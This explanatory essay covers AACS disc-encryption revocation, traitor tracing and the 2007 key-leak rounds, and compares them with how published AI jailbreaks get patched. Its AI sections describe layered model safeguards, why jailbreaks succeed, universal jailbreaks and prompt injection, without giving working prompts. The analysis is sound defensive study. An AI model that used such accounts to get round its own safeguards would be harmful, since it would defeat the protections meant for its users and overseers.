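# AACS key revocation and the patching of published AI jailbreaks

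## What a leaked AACS key is and what a jailbreak is

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) is the encryption scheme that protects films on HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two high-definition disc formats that went on sale in 2006. *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, by the IBM researchers Jin and Lotspiech (2007), dates its founding to July 2004 and lists eight founding companies, including Disney, Warner Brothers, Sony, Microsoft and IBM. A licensing body, AACS LA, issues secret keys to the makers of disc players. The designers expected some of those keys to leak, so they planned for revocation, in which AACS LA changes new discs so that a named set of leaked keys cannot open them. Keys leaked in early 2007 and AACS LA revoked them that spring, but a company selling copying software had a new way to open the repaired discs before the first of them officially went on sale.

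From the outside, jailbreaks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow much the same pattern as leaked AACS keys. Someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The company that runs the model changes something, the jailbreak stops working or works less often, and then another one appears.

### Why a player has to hold a secret

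An encryption key is a number that a program needs to unscramble data. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Decryption Code Released*, a January 2007 post on a blog by Princeton computer scientists, describes how AACS uses these keys. The disc's producer scrambles the film with a random title key, then encrypts the title key so that only approved players can recover it, and stores it on the same disc. The player uses its built-in keys to decrypt the title key, then uses the title key to unscramble the film.

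A player also has to work offline, so everything it needs to play a disc must be on the disc or in the player. Because anyone can buy the disc and read its data, the secret has to be stored in the player.

This is an unusual use of cryptography. When two people exchange encrypted messages, the encryption protects them from an eavesdropper. With a film disc, the buyer is both the intended recipient and the person the studio wants to stop from copying the film. BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed AACS Encryption* quotes an observer who said "The keys have to be inside the player", so the makers can only make them hard to get. The same observer saw no sign that anyone was breaking the encryption. People were finding keys that were already inside the products they had. Throughout the events of 2007, keys leaked but nobody broke the cipher AACS uses.

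Some players protect their keys better than others. A standalone box can store its keys in a chip, but a software player runs on an ordinary computer, where the owner can inspect any program. After the earlier DVD scheme failed, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999) that the computer must at some point hold both the key and the unscrambled film to show it. Makers can disguise the code that handles the key, but Schneier thought this only delays an attacker by a couple of weeks. Tamperproof hardware would solve the problem, but he thought it was largely a myth. The scheme also only has to be broken once, because one skilled person can write a program that everybody else can use.

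Schneier concluded that copy protection cannot work. His argument supports a slightly weaker claim, that a key in a software player will come out sooner or later. It doesn't establish when that will happen or how much a studio will lose in the meantime. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), an evaluation of an extra layer of protection designed to work alongside AACS, accepted that no protection inside a player can withstand every attack. It still argued for protecting discs, on the grounds that piracy does most of its financial harm in the first few weeks after a title's release, so a delay is worth paying for. If that is right, the useful things to know about a protection scheme are how long it resists attack and how fast its owners can repair it.

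### CSS, which nobody could mend

DVDs used an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Matsushita and Toshiba presented it to the film studios in 1996, and the studios began selling DVDs in early 1997. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that in late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms had worked out the CSS algorithm and keys from a licensed player. They used these to make DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs, and Johansen posted it on his website.

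The studios learned of DeCSS in October and sent letters to the operators of sites that offered it, some of whom took it down. In January 2000 they sued the publisher of *2600*, a hacker magazine, and won a preliminary injunction. The magazine removed its copy but kept a list of links to others, which had grown to nearly five hundred by July. None of these legal actions made the discs harder to decrypt.

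The reason is how CSS distributed its keys. According to Schneier, each DVD carried about 400 copies of its own decryption key, each locked under a different player key, so anyone with one player key could open every DVD. Independent Security Evaluators noted that CSS gave the same keys to every player of a given model. The licensors could in principle have left the copy locked under a leaked player key off new discs, but then new films would not have played for any honest owner of that model. Jin and Lotspiech state that CSS could not revoke users because it was a shared-key scheme.

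Within weeks, leaving a leaked key off new discs had become useless even in theory. Stevenson (1999) reported in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* that the ciphers were so weak that a copier hardly needed a player's key. Better ciphers would have fixed this, but CSS had a separate design fault, which was that it could shut out one copier only by also shutting out thousands of customers.

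AACS addressed both. It uses a strong modern cipher, and its specification gives each player its own set of keys, so AACS LA can cut off one player without affecting the others. But revocation protects only future titles, as Independent Security Evaluators pointed out before any AACS disc was on sale. A leaked key still opens every disc it could open when it leaked.

### Two dates that people confuse

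A program for decrypting HD DVDs appeared in late December 2006 without any keys, and keys for individual titles reached public websites in January 2007. The famous processing key, which many players share, followed on 11 February 2007.

Each title key decrypted only one film, so somebody had to find and publish a new one for every release. AACS LA confirmed on 24 January that title keys were in public circulation, as Stereophile's *AACS We Have Not Been Hacked* reported. Halderman (2007), in *AACS*, a post on the Princeton blog four days after the processing key was discovered, relayed the finder's statement that this one key could decrypt all the HD DVD and Blu-ray discs then in existence.

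### Deployed models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand, and nobody can point to the few that hold a given fact or habit as they could point to an entry in a list.

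A model is deployed once people outside the laboratory are using it. In the usual arrangement the provider runs the model on its own computers. A user types a prompt into a website, or sends it from another program, and the answer comes back. The user never holds the model. (Some developers do release their models' parameters for anyone to download. Such open-weight models are out of the developer's hands from that day, and resemble a disc already sold.)

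A model trained on a wide range of text can give some help to someone who wants to build a weapon, break into a computer network or defraud strangers. Safeguards are the measures that providers take to prevent this. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which reports on the International AI Safety Report, describes them as layers. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful prompts. After release, filters may check the model's inputs and outputs. These include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block text they classify as harmful. Developers also track how people use the released model. They use several layers because each one misses something, and they hope that another will catch it. A press release for the same report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says many safeguards are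 improving but calls current techniques for managing risk "fallible".

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have withheld. Jailbreaks are possible because refusal is a learned tendency. The model is trained on many examples of requests to decline and generalises from them, mostly well, but the same request can be made in any number of wordings and settings, and the training covers only some of them. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so the next user who makes the same request in ordinary words still gets a refusal. It differs from the theft of a model's parameters because nothing is stolen. In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document to misdirect a model that is working for somebody else.

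Jailbreaks vary in scope, as keys do. Some work for one narrow kind of request. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests, which makes it more like the processing key than a title key. It is less reliable than either key, because the same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, while a correct key opens its disc every time.

The attackers also have different access. The owner of a software player has the secret key on their own computer and can study the player unobserved for as long as they like. The user of a deployed model sees only its answers, and every attempt passes through the provider's machines, which may record it. In both cases, the product has to serve the same people who might attack it. A player that never decrypted a film would be useless, and a model that refused every question touching on chemistry or computer security would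 fail many users with legitimate questions.

### Break, round and patch time

The question is whether a published jailbreak gets blocked the way a published key does, how long that takes, and whether a new one follows. Comparing the two requires a few terms that apply to both.

A *break* is any working way around a safeguard, whether a leaked key or a jailbreak. A *public break* is one that someone has published. Publication helps the defender as well as the attacker. Revocation is useless until the licensor knows which players' keys have leaked, as Independent Security Evaluators stressed, and the licensor can learn this immediately from a set of keys posted on a forum. A model's provider depends less on publication because it can search its own traffic for unpublished jailbreaks, whereas AACS LA could not see what people did with players at home.

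*Patch time* is the time from the publication or report of a break to the day it stops working on new discs or on the deployed model. A *round* is one public break, its repair, and the wait until the next break.

Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported on 18 May that discs due out on 22 May would be the first to shut out the leaked keys. Counted from 11 February, the patch time for the processing key in this first full AACS round was 100 days. The wait for the next break was negative, because SlySoft, a company in Antigua, had updated its copying program to handle the new discs on 17 May, five days before they were due out, apparently using a key it had kept in reserve. If piracy does most of its damage in a title's first few weeks, a patch time of 100 days is a poor result even without SlySoft, since the old key still opened many films throughout their best-selling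 period.

"Patch" means different things for discs and for models. An AACS patch changes only discs that have not yet been pressed, so the leaked key will always open existing ones. Owners of an affected player must also install an update with new keys before they can watch new releases. People also call that update a patch, but "patch time" here refers to the change to the discs.

An AI provider is much better placed than AACS LA to distribute a repair. When it repairs a deployed model, it changes the system its customers are using, so the repair can reach all of them on the same day. Older versions remain exposed only if the provider still serves them, for instance as fixed, dated snapshots that some customers rely on.

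It is harder to say what has been repaired after a jailbreak than after a key leak. A revoked key fails on a new disc, and anyone with the disc can check this. After a provider responds to a jailbreak, the published wording may fail while a rewording succeeds, or the original may still work one time in twenty instead of one time in two. A patch time for a model therefore means little unless the testers state which prompts they tried, how many times they tried them, and what rate of failure they counted as a repair.

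## How AACS shuts out a leaked key

AACS uses several intermediate keys between the keys inside a player and the film on a disc, and the damage from a leak depends on which key is exposed.

### From device keys to the film

According to *Advanced Access Content System* (AACS LA, 2019), the specification book for film discs, every player holds 253 secret device keys, which the manufacturer builds in. When somebody inserts a disc, the player first reads the Media Key Block (MKB), which AACS LA prepares and the pressing plant puts on the disc. The MKB holds many encrypted copies of one number, the media key, each meant for a different group of players. The player looks up its group, calculates that group's processing key from its device keys, and uses it to decrypt the group's copy of the media key.

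Next, the player combines the media key with the Volume ID to produce another key. This key decrypts the title key, which decrypts the film. The plant stores the Volume ID on the disc in a form that consumer recorders cannot duplicate, so a bit-by-bit copy of the data on a blank disc will not play.

All players that AACS LA has not revoked derive the same media key, though they start from different device keys and may use different processing keys.

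| Leaked key | Who shares it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Title key | All players, for one title | One film |
| Media key | All players, for one MKB | Every disc made with that MKB |
| Processing key | One group of players | Every disc whose MKB lists that group |
| Device keys | One player, or all players with the same set | Every disc that the player can open, including new ones until AACS LA revokes the set |

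The keys also differ in how much they reveal about their source. A title key or media key is the same for every player, so it doesn't reveal which player it came from. A processing key narrows the source to one group of players, and a set of device keys narrows it to the player or players that hold it. According to Halderman, an attacker who has a player's device keys can publish them, which lets anyone decrypt any available disc but also shows AACS LA exactly what to revoke. The attacker can instead publish only title keys and keep using the device keys, but then needs a new title key for every film.

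### Dividing the players into groups

To revoke a player, AACS LA has to get the media key to every player except that one. One way is to put a separately encrypted copy on the disc for each remaining player, but at 16 bytes a copy, a billion players would need 16 gigabytes, about as much room as the film itself. The opposite approach is to create a key for every possible combination of players, so that each disc needs only one copy. But the number of combinations doubles with every player added, so no player could store its share of the keys.

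*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) described a compromise called the subset-difference method. A stateless receiver, such as an offline disc player, cannot update itself between messages, so it has to work from the current message and the secrets it started with.

The method places the players at the ends of a tree that splits in two at each level. With eight players, the smallest branches are the single players. Above them are the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then the fours 1–4 and 5–8, and at the top all eight. A permitted group is one branch minus a smaller branch inside it, such as "all eight except player 3" or "players 1–4 except the pair 1–2". There is also one group containing every player. Each group has its own processing key.

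To revoke some players, AACS LA divides the rest into as few of these groups as possible and puts one encrypted copy of the media key on the disc for each group.

| Players to revoke | Groups that receive the media key | Copies on the disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | 1 |
| 3 | All eight except 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | All eight except the pair 3–4 | 1 |
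| 1 and 3 | 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3; all eight except 1–4 | 3 |

To revoke players 3 and 6, AACS LA must use groups that each exclude both players. If it used "all eight except 3" and "all eight except 6", player 6 could open the first copy and player 3 the second. With the two groups in the table, neither player can open either copy. Pooling their keys doesn't help, because neither player has any keys for the half of the tree that contains the other. Naor and colleagues prove in general that revoked players cannot recover the message even if they all combine their secrets, provided the underlying ciphers are sound.

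### How a player gets its keys

A player in this small tree belongs to 17 groups, so the simplest arrangement would give it 17 processing keys. In a tree of four million players, a player would need nearly 17 million. The method avoids this by letting the player calculate keys as needed.

For every branch of two or more players, the licensing body picks a random secret label for the top of the branch. A one-way function turns that label into a label for the left half of the branch, a label for the right half, and a processing key. Applying the function to the new labels gives the labels and processing keys further down. Anyone with a label can work out everything below it but can't work back up.

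Player 5, for example, receives three labels for the full tree of eight, one for each branch beside its own path (1–4, 7–8 and player 6). It can use the label for 1–4 to calculate the label for 3–4, then the label for player 3, and finally the processing key for "all eight except 3". Player 3 receives the labels for 5–8, 1–2 and player 4, none of which leads to its own label, so it cannot calculate that key. Each player can therefore calculate the keys for all the groups that include it and no others.

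Player 5 needs two more labels for the branch 5–8, one for the pair 5–6, and a last key for the case where nobody has been revoked, for a total of seven. For *N* players, the total is ½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1, or roughly (log₂ *N*)²/2 when *N* is large.

The number of copies on the disc depends only on how many players the licensing body revokes. Revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 copies, a maximum which the last row of the table reaches. For players revoked at random, Naor and colleagues proved that the average is at most 1.38*r*, and their simulations gave about 1.25*r*. They also describe a simpler method that uses only whole branches. With that method, revoking player 3 would take three copies (for players 1–2, player 4 and players 5–8), and revoking one player in a tree of two billion would take 31. The subset-difference method needs one copy in each case, but players must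 store more labels.

### What AACS adopted

AACS uses this method, the subset-difference tree, which appears in both the February 2006 revision of AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* and the final specification. AACS LA calls the stored labels device keys. Each additional group takes 21 bytes of the MKB, of which 5 identify the group and 16 hold the encrypted media key. AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 groups per revocation, so each revoked player adds about 27 bytes. A hundred thousand revocations would take less than 3 megabytes, which is negligible on a disc that holds many gigabytes.

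The specification gives players 31-bit numbers, enough for about two billion players. One tree of that size would require 497 labels per player, but AACS players have 253. A reader of the Princeton blog pointed out that 253 is 22 × 23 / 2, the number of labels for a tree with 22 levels. Dividing the two billion numbers into trees of that height gives 512 trees of about four million players each. The specification does not confirm this layout, but it fits both the arithmetic and the number of processing keys found on actual discs.

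AACS LA allows a set of device keys to be unique to one player or shared by several. Revoking a shared set cuts off every player that holds it, including those of honest owners. The specification describes revocation as a normal, expected event for out-of-date software players and calls for updates to be as seamless as possible.

The other choice limits the usefulness of keys leaked from a standalone player. Most of these players need an extra number, Key Conversion Data, to get a usable media key, and they read it from the disc separately from the MKB. Their device keys therefore do not work directly in players that lack this step. A speaker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a 2007 meeting of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that PC drives do not read this number, and perhaps cannot. If so, hardware keys are of little use to someone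 copying discs on a computer, and software players are the more attractive target.

### Why one processing key opened every disc

In February 2007, just after the first processing key appeared, Ed Felten wrote on the same Princeton blog as Halderman that all existing discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, and that every player could calculate exactly one of them. Every disc on sale therefore contained a copy of its media key encrypted under the leaked key. Anyone could use that key in place of a player's own, so it didn't matter which player a disc's buyer owned.

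This resulted from how AACS LA used the system. AACS LA could have divided the players differently from one disc to the next, which Felten thought perfectly feasible. One processing key would then have opened far fewer discs, and the attacker would have had to extract and publish many keys.

AACS LA cannot cancel a processing key. Players that people already own can calculate the key from labels stored inside them, and existing discs contain copies of the media key encrypted under it. AACS LA can only ensure that new discs contain nothing the key can decrypt.

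Suppose that every disc so far has used a single group of all eight players in the tree, and that the group's processing key leaks from player 3. On new discs, AACS LA could use two groups instead, 1–4 and 5–8. The leaked key would not open these discs, and honest owners would notice no change. But the attacker still has player 3, whose device keys are enough to calculate the processing key for 1–4. Regrouping the players therefore works only until the attacker calculates that key. A lasting repair has to exclude player 3, so AACS LA must find out that player 3 was the source of the leak.

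### Finding the source

Independent Security Evaluators argued that revocation is practical only if the licensing body knows which players' keys have leaked and if breaking into a player is rare or expensive. The firm doubted that AACS met either condition. Once someone has worked out how to break into one player of a certain model, breaking into another may cost little more than its shop price, so an attacker can replace each revoked player. The licensing body must then keep finding and revoking single players or revoke the whole model, including those of honest customers. The firm was evaluating an add-on to AACS, so its report was always likely to dwell on such gaps. Its objection about cheap replacements is still valid, and the tree does not solve that problem.

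If an attacker releases a set of device keys, AACS LA can look up their source. A single processing key narrows the search to one group in 512, or about 0.2% of all players. That may be enough when few products are under suspicion. One reader of Felten's post asked why tracing was needed when all the hackers were using the same two software players.

Some attackers keep their keys hidden but let others benefit from them. They may distribute a program that decrypts discs, or run a website that accepts a disc's header and returns its title key. AACS LA can identify the hidden keys by using test headers. In the basic method, as Halderman explained it, the licensing body makes up a header that only about half of all players could open, submits it without having to press a disc, and sees whether a title key comes back. If there are eight players and the hidden keys are those of player 3, a header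 for players 1–4 succeeds, one for players 1–2 fails, and one for player 3 alone succeeds. Each test roughly halves the number of suspects, so eight players take three tests and two billion would take 31.

A program that contains several players' keys, or that works only some of the time, needs a more careful test. Naor and colleagues start with a header of *m* groups that the program opens with some probability *p* greater than one half. They replace the encrypted copies with random numbers, one group at a time. The program cannot succeed when all *m* copies are random, so its success rate must have dropped by at least *p*/*m* at some step. If that drop is too large to come from a weakness in the ciphers, the group whose copy was replaced at that step contains a leaked player. The tester splits that group in two and repeats the procedure until it reaches either a single player or a set of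 groups that the program can no longer open. In the second case, AACS LA can put those groups on new discs to shut out the program without affecting honest players, even though nobody has identified the source.

The proof assumes that the tester can reset the program to its original state after each attempt, and that the program does not shut down when it detects a test. These assumptions are reasonable for software that AACS LA can run in its own laboratory. A website is harder to test because its operator can keep a record of requests. Halderman's readers suggested defences, such as answering only when the header matches one on a disc sold in shops, or only when every hidden key can open it. Halderman replied that, with three hidden keys, the second defence would only make tracing take about three times as long. He had no such answer to the first, and he noted that an operator can also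 restrict who may submit headers.

### Sequence keys and marked films

Test headers don't work against an attacker who releases only title keys or decrypted films, because there is nothing to test. For these cases, AACS has sequence keys, which make different players produce slightly different copies of the same film.

Jin and Lotspiech describe a scheme in which the disc holds 16 variants of each of 15 short passages in a film. The variants look the same to a viewer. Each player can decrypt only one variant of each passage, and the variants it can decrypt follow one of 256 patterns. Any two patterns differ in at least 14 of the 15 passages, so an investigator can recognise the pattern even from a damaged copy. If each passage lasts two seconds, the variants add 450 seconds of video, which is within the 10% of extra disc space that Jin and Lotspiech give as the practical limit.

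One film narrows the search to about one in every 256 players. The next film distributes its patterns differently, so a second copy from the same player narrows the search by another factor of 256. After four films the investigator can distinguish 256⁴ players, about 4.3 billion. A player's pattern for each film depends on its sequence keys. According to AACS LA, each player holds 256 of these keys, one from each column of a large table. Many players share any single key, but no two players have many keys in common.

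The same principle applies when the attacker publishes title keys instead of films, because the variant passages need their own keys, which differ from player to player.

Independent Security Evaluators put the number of titles needed at four to six, in line with this arithmetic, and saw three ways around the scheme:

- An attacker can buy a new player before the fourth film.
- An attacker who finds the variant passages can cut them out, and a viewer may hardly miss 10 to 30 seconds spread over a whole film.
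- Several attackers can mix passages from different players, in which case the investigator may need as many as six titles for each player involved.

The speaker at the CCC meeting added that a large enough coalition might produce a mixture that points to an innocent owner.

Revoking sequence keys is also less exact than revoking device keys. Thousands of honest players share each leaked sequence key, so AACS LA cannot simply withdraw it. Instead, a player whose key in one column has leaked can try again with its key from another. An honest player fails only if its keys in all the columns on offer have leaked. With *m* keys per column, *r* hacked players and *c* columns, Jin and Lotspiech give the probability that an honest player fails as (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*r*)^*c*. Adding columns protects honest owners but weakens tracing, because the film's variants have to be divided among the columns.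 In one of their examples, where the hacked players all come from one manufacturer's allotment of keys, the system can handle at most 32 hacked players. In the revision of May 2009, AACS LA introduced a new type of MKB that takes over the tracing function, with what it describes as an effectively unlimited capacity to respond to attacks.

Sequence keys help only if discs use them. In February 2007 Felten had not found them on any disc he and his colleagues had seen, or found any report of their use, and he could not explain why the licensing body had designed such an elaborate tool and then not used it. Several readers suspected that the production software was not ready. Jin and Lotspiech, writing the same year, insisted that tracing and revocation need each other, and called tracing without revocation "practically useless". AACS LA had the opposite problem on the early discs, because it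 could revoke players precisely but had little beyond the leaked keys themselves to identify which ones to revoke.

### Old discs stay open

Each time AACS LA changes the list of revoked players, it raises the MKB's version number and supplies the new block for later pressings. Earlier discs keep the old block, so a leaked key can still decrypt them, and an honest owner whose player AACS LA has revoked can still play them.

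Some AACS lists can affect discs that have already been released. A PC drive stores the newest list of revoked player programs it has read from any disc and won't work with a program on that list. Inserting a new disc can therefore stop an old program from playing old films in that drive. Players also store a list of revoked titles, which AACS LA can use against unauthorised discs. But these lists only restrict licensed equipment. They don't change the encrypted data on an old disc, so anyone who has that data, its Volume ID and a working key can still decrypt the film.

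A late repair therefore does permanent harm. The leaked key will always open the discs pressed before the leak, and also any that a studio presses with the old MKB afterwards.

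## The rounds of publication and revocation since December 2006

### The first round

On 26 December 2006 a person using the name muslix64 posted BackupHDDVD, a program for decrypting HD DVDs, on Doom9, a forum about video software. The program came without the title keys it needed, but other members soon found some, and on 13 January somebody uploaded the first copied film, *Serenity*, to a file-sharing site. Later that month Freedom to Tinker reported that websites claimed to hold title keys for about fifty discs, roughly a third of the HD DVDs on sale at Amazon. The post named WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a PC, as the source of the keys, and a rival program, PowerDVD, as a possible second source. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, denied that its program was a source.

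On 11 February a Doom9 member called arnezami posted the processing key. Eight days later, *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (2007) announced a commercial program that handled all known titles automatically, so buyers didn't need to know about keys. The device key of WinDVD 8 appeared on 24 February. *AACS Device Key Found* (henrypijames, 2007), a post on the news site Slashdot, credited the find to another Doom9 member and said the key would decrypt any film WinDVD 8 could play.

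AACS LA announced the revocation on 6 April 2007, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), which quoted the notice on 13 April. Accounts of the response often give the date as 16 April, which is the date on AACS LA's *Response to Reports of Attacks on AACS Technology* (2007), but that copy of the notice is labelled "Updated URLs". Corel, which owned WinDVD, also released an update with new keys on 6 April. Discs mastered after 23 April would not play in the old version, and the first of them went on sale on 22 May.

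| Event | Date | Days before 22 May 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of BackupHDDVD | 26 December 2006 | 147 |
| Upload of the first copied film | 13 January 2007 | 129 |
| Publication of the processing key | 11 February | 100 |
| Publication of the WinDVD device key | 24 February | 87 |
| First announcement of the revocation | 6 April | 46 |
| Cut-off for mastering discs with the old MKB | 23 April | 29 |

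The patch time is therefore 147 days from the first tool or 100 days from the processing key. The longer figure is a little unfair to AACS LA, because the new discs did not affect BackupHDDVD, which still worked with any valid key. The processing key is a better starting point because the new discs did stop it from working. The device key also mattered, because it ruled out the simpler repair of regrouping the players.

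### Why the repair took 100 days

Richard Doherty, a Microsoft strategist closely involved with AACS LA, said that AACS had "the technical means to revoke overnight". *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007) reports that he attributed the delay to the licence, which generally gave player makers 90 days to fix their product and get the new version to customers. Without that time, people who had paid for both the player and the film would find that the player would not play the film.

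The dates suggest that this notice period accounts for nearly all of the delay. Ninety days before 22 May is 21 February, ten days after arnezami's post. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), a later version of the contract that player makers sign, splits the 90 days when many copies of a player share the leaked key. AACS LA holds back the new MKB for 60 days, and nobody may sell discs that contain it for 30 days after that. Sixty days before the cut-off of 23 April 2007 is 22 February, almost the same starting date. If the 2007 licence worked in the same way, AACS LA took about ten days to act and then waited for the contract's notice period to end.

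The 2022 contract is no faster. Before the 90 days begin, AACS LA must ask for the maker's consent, and the maker has 15 days to reply. A maker that objects can go to arbitration, where whoever wants the key revoked must prove that the grounds exist. AACS LA may also add up to 90 days if the maker has a workable plan for repairing players it has already sold. Without a dispute, the contract allows about 105 days between the request and the sale of the first repaired disc, or 195 with the full extension. Shared device keys also expire automatically in the first scheduled MKB after 17 months, whether or not they have leaked, so even a key stolen and kept secret has a limited life.

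Freedom to Tinker offered a different explanation in April 2007. It argued that new keys are quick to issue, but that if an update changed nothing else, attackers could repeat their earlier analysis and get the new keys immediately. The makers therefore had to restructure their programs, which takes months. One reader replied that commercial tools made the restructuring easy, and blamed the delay on the time needed to coordinate studios, software companies and pressing plants. These explanations are compatible, since all of this work could go on during the notice period, but how much a shorter period would have helped depends on how long the work took. A later Freedom to Tinker post estimated that mastering and shipping discs would take at least several weeks whatever the contract said.

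Revocation also affected people who had copied nothing. In *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2*, the Los Angeles Times expected WinDVD's users to have about three months to install the update, but the first repaired discs went on sale 46 days after the update's release. The newspaper warned that anyone who missed the update risked losing the use of the program for older films too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) added that films from file-sharing networks carry no revocation blacklists, which gives honest customers another reason to download them. The studios reportedly postponed several releases until the new software was ready.

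### Whether the system had worked

AACS LA maintained throughout that nobody had broken its system. In its January statement, which Stereophile printed in full, it blamed "specific implementations" and reminded player makers of their duty to protect their keys. In April Michael Ayers, who chaired its business group, said in *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* that all the attacks were on individual players. He argued that some lag was inevitable because the industry had to investigate an attack and then give manufacturers and studios time to respond. Doherty compared the leak to leaving house keys in the street, since there is nothing wrong with the locks and the owner can change them.

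Doherty's comparison to a householder changing the locks is a fair description of the engineering. The cipher was not broken, and customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer opened them. But unlike a householder, AACS LA could change the locks only on discs that had not yet been made. By early April, hackers had unlocked more than 100 HD DVD films and well over 50 on Blu-ray, according to the Los Angeles Times.

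Freedom to Tinker judged the system by how long attackers would need to extract keys from each new version of the player software. If they needed only a few weeks, AACS LA would be nearly as well off not revoking the leaked keys. The post guessed that extraction would take about three weeks from the software's release, until 27 April.

### SlySoft's reserved key

That date passed without a public break. On 17 May, SlySoft released a test version of AnyDVD HD that decrypted the new discs. This was 41 days after the WinDVD update and five days before the discs were due in shops. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that the software worked on a copy of *The Matrix Trilogy* that a seller had shipped early.

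The Los Angeles Times had expected the PowerDVD update to disable SlySoft's program, which it said depended on a key from that player. That may well have been true of the old version. Freedom to Tinker concluded that SlySoft had extracted a key from a different player, kept it secret, and switched to it once AACS LA had blacklisted the others. In that case, the 41 days don't measure how long it takes to break a player, because SlySoft may have had the key for months.

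AACS LA could find the new source by examining SlySoft's program, but revoking it required another 90 days' notice, during which the studios would keep selling discs that the key could open.

At this point only SlySoft was known to have a working key. On 23 May, the day after the discs went on sale, an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on Freedom to Tinker. Arnezami confirmed it about a week later, and Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reported the leak on 30 May. HITBSecNews' *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007) noted that the people finding keys had become less open. A few months earlier they had described their methods as they worked, which helped others join in but also showed AACS LA what needed fixing.

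### The letters and the Digg revolt

Before the first repair arrived, AACS LA also tried to get the old processing key off the internet. On 17 April its lawyers wrote to Google demanding the removal of pages that carried the key, and dozens of similar letters went to other sites. As EFF explained, AACS LA claimed that hosting the key broke the US ban on trafficking in tools for getting round copy protection, which the studios had used against *2600* over DeCSS. *AACS starts sending take down notices* (2007) reproduced the letter to Google. One of the web addresses listed in the letter contained digits of the key, so the letter itself helped to spread them.

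Digg, a site where users voted news stories onto the front page, received a letter and began deleting stories about the key on 1 May. Its users responded by submitting more. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, submissions arrived faster than staff could cancel them, and for a time the whole front page consisted of links to the key. That night Digg gave up, and its founder, Kevin Rose, posted the key himself.

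By the next morning, a Google search for the key returned nearly 300,000 pages. Two days later, the BBC put the figure at almost 700,000 in an interview with Ayers. Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007) quoted that interview and gave its own count of more than 802,000. Search engines only estimate such totals, as the gap between two figures from about the same day suggests, but the increase is clear enough. Before the letters, the key had been on a few websites for two months, where mostly enthusiasts saw it.

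Ayers told Healey (2007), in *AACS Diggs a hole*, that AACS LA ran the campaign to limit copying until the old players stopped working, and to show that it would not stand idly by. The first reason looks weak because the letter to Google went out 65 days after the key's publication and 35 days before the repaired discs went on sale. Anyone who wanted to copy a film had also been able to buy SlySoft's program since February. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) objected more generally that the studios had failed to stop people sharing copied films, which are huge files, so they had no hope of stopping them sharing a sixteen-byte key.

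Richard Neff, a lawyer quoted in *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007), thought AACS LA would do better to come up with a new code than to sue a quarter of a million people. AACS LA was already doing so, and Ayers said in the same article that the studios had begun shipping discs that the posted key could not open. The extra publicity probably caused little extra copying, since the key is useless without a program to apply it, but it made the public far more aware of the leak just as AACS LA was about to fix it. Takedowns had worked a little better against programs. A website that collected title keys had offered a version of BackupHDDVD that fetched them automatically, but removed the program after a legal complaint.

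### From version 4 to version 12

Later rounds drew less attention. The table lists each MKB version known to have reached shops by early 2009, with the number of days from its first release to its first recorded break. AACS LA never used versions 2, 5 or 6, and little is known about version 11.

| MKB version | Early titles | First release | First recorded break | Days | Who opened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
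| 1 | *The Last Samurai* | 18 April 2006 | 11 February 2007 | 299 | Doom9 member, public key |
| 3 | *The Matrix Trilogy* | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | −5 | SlySoft |
| 3 | as above | 22 May 2007 | 23 May 2007 | 1 | Anonymous, public key |
| 4 | *Transformers*, *Spider-Man 3* | not recorded | 30 October 2007 | unknown | SlySoft |
| 7 | *Alvin and the Chipmunks* | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 | SlySoft |
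| 8 | *The Forbidden Kingdom* | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | 0 | SlySoft |
| 9 | not recorded | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 198 | Doom9 members, public key |
| 10 | not recorded | not recorded | 20 March 2009 | unknown | Doom9 members, public key |
| 12 | *Body of Lies* | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 | Doom9 member |

The wait jumped from nothing to more than six months in the autumn of 2008, but this does not by itself show that AACS became much stronger, because the dates mix two kinds of break. The dates for versions 4, 7 and 8 record when a company updated a program it sold, while those for versions 9, 10 and 12 record when hobbyists reported their results on a forum. SlySoft may have opened version 9 discs months before anyone posted a key for them. Version 3 has a date of each kind, and its key was made public six days after SlySoft's update.

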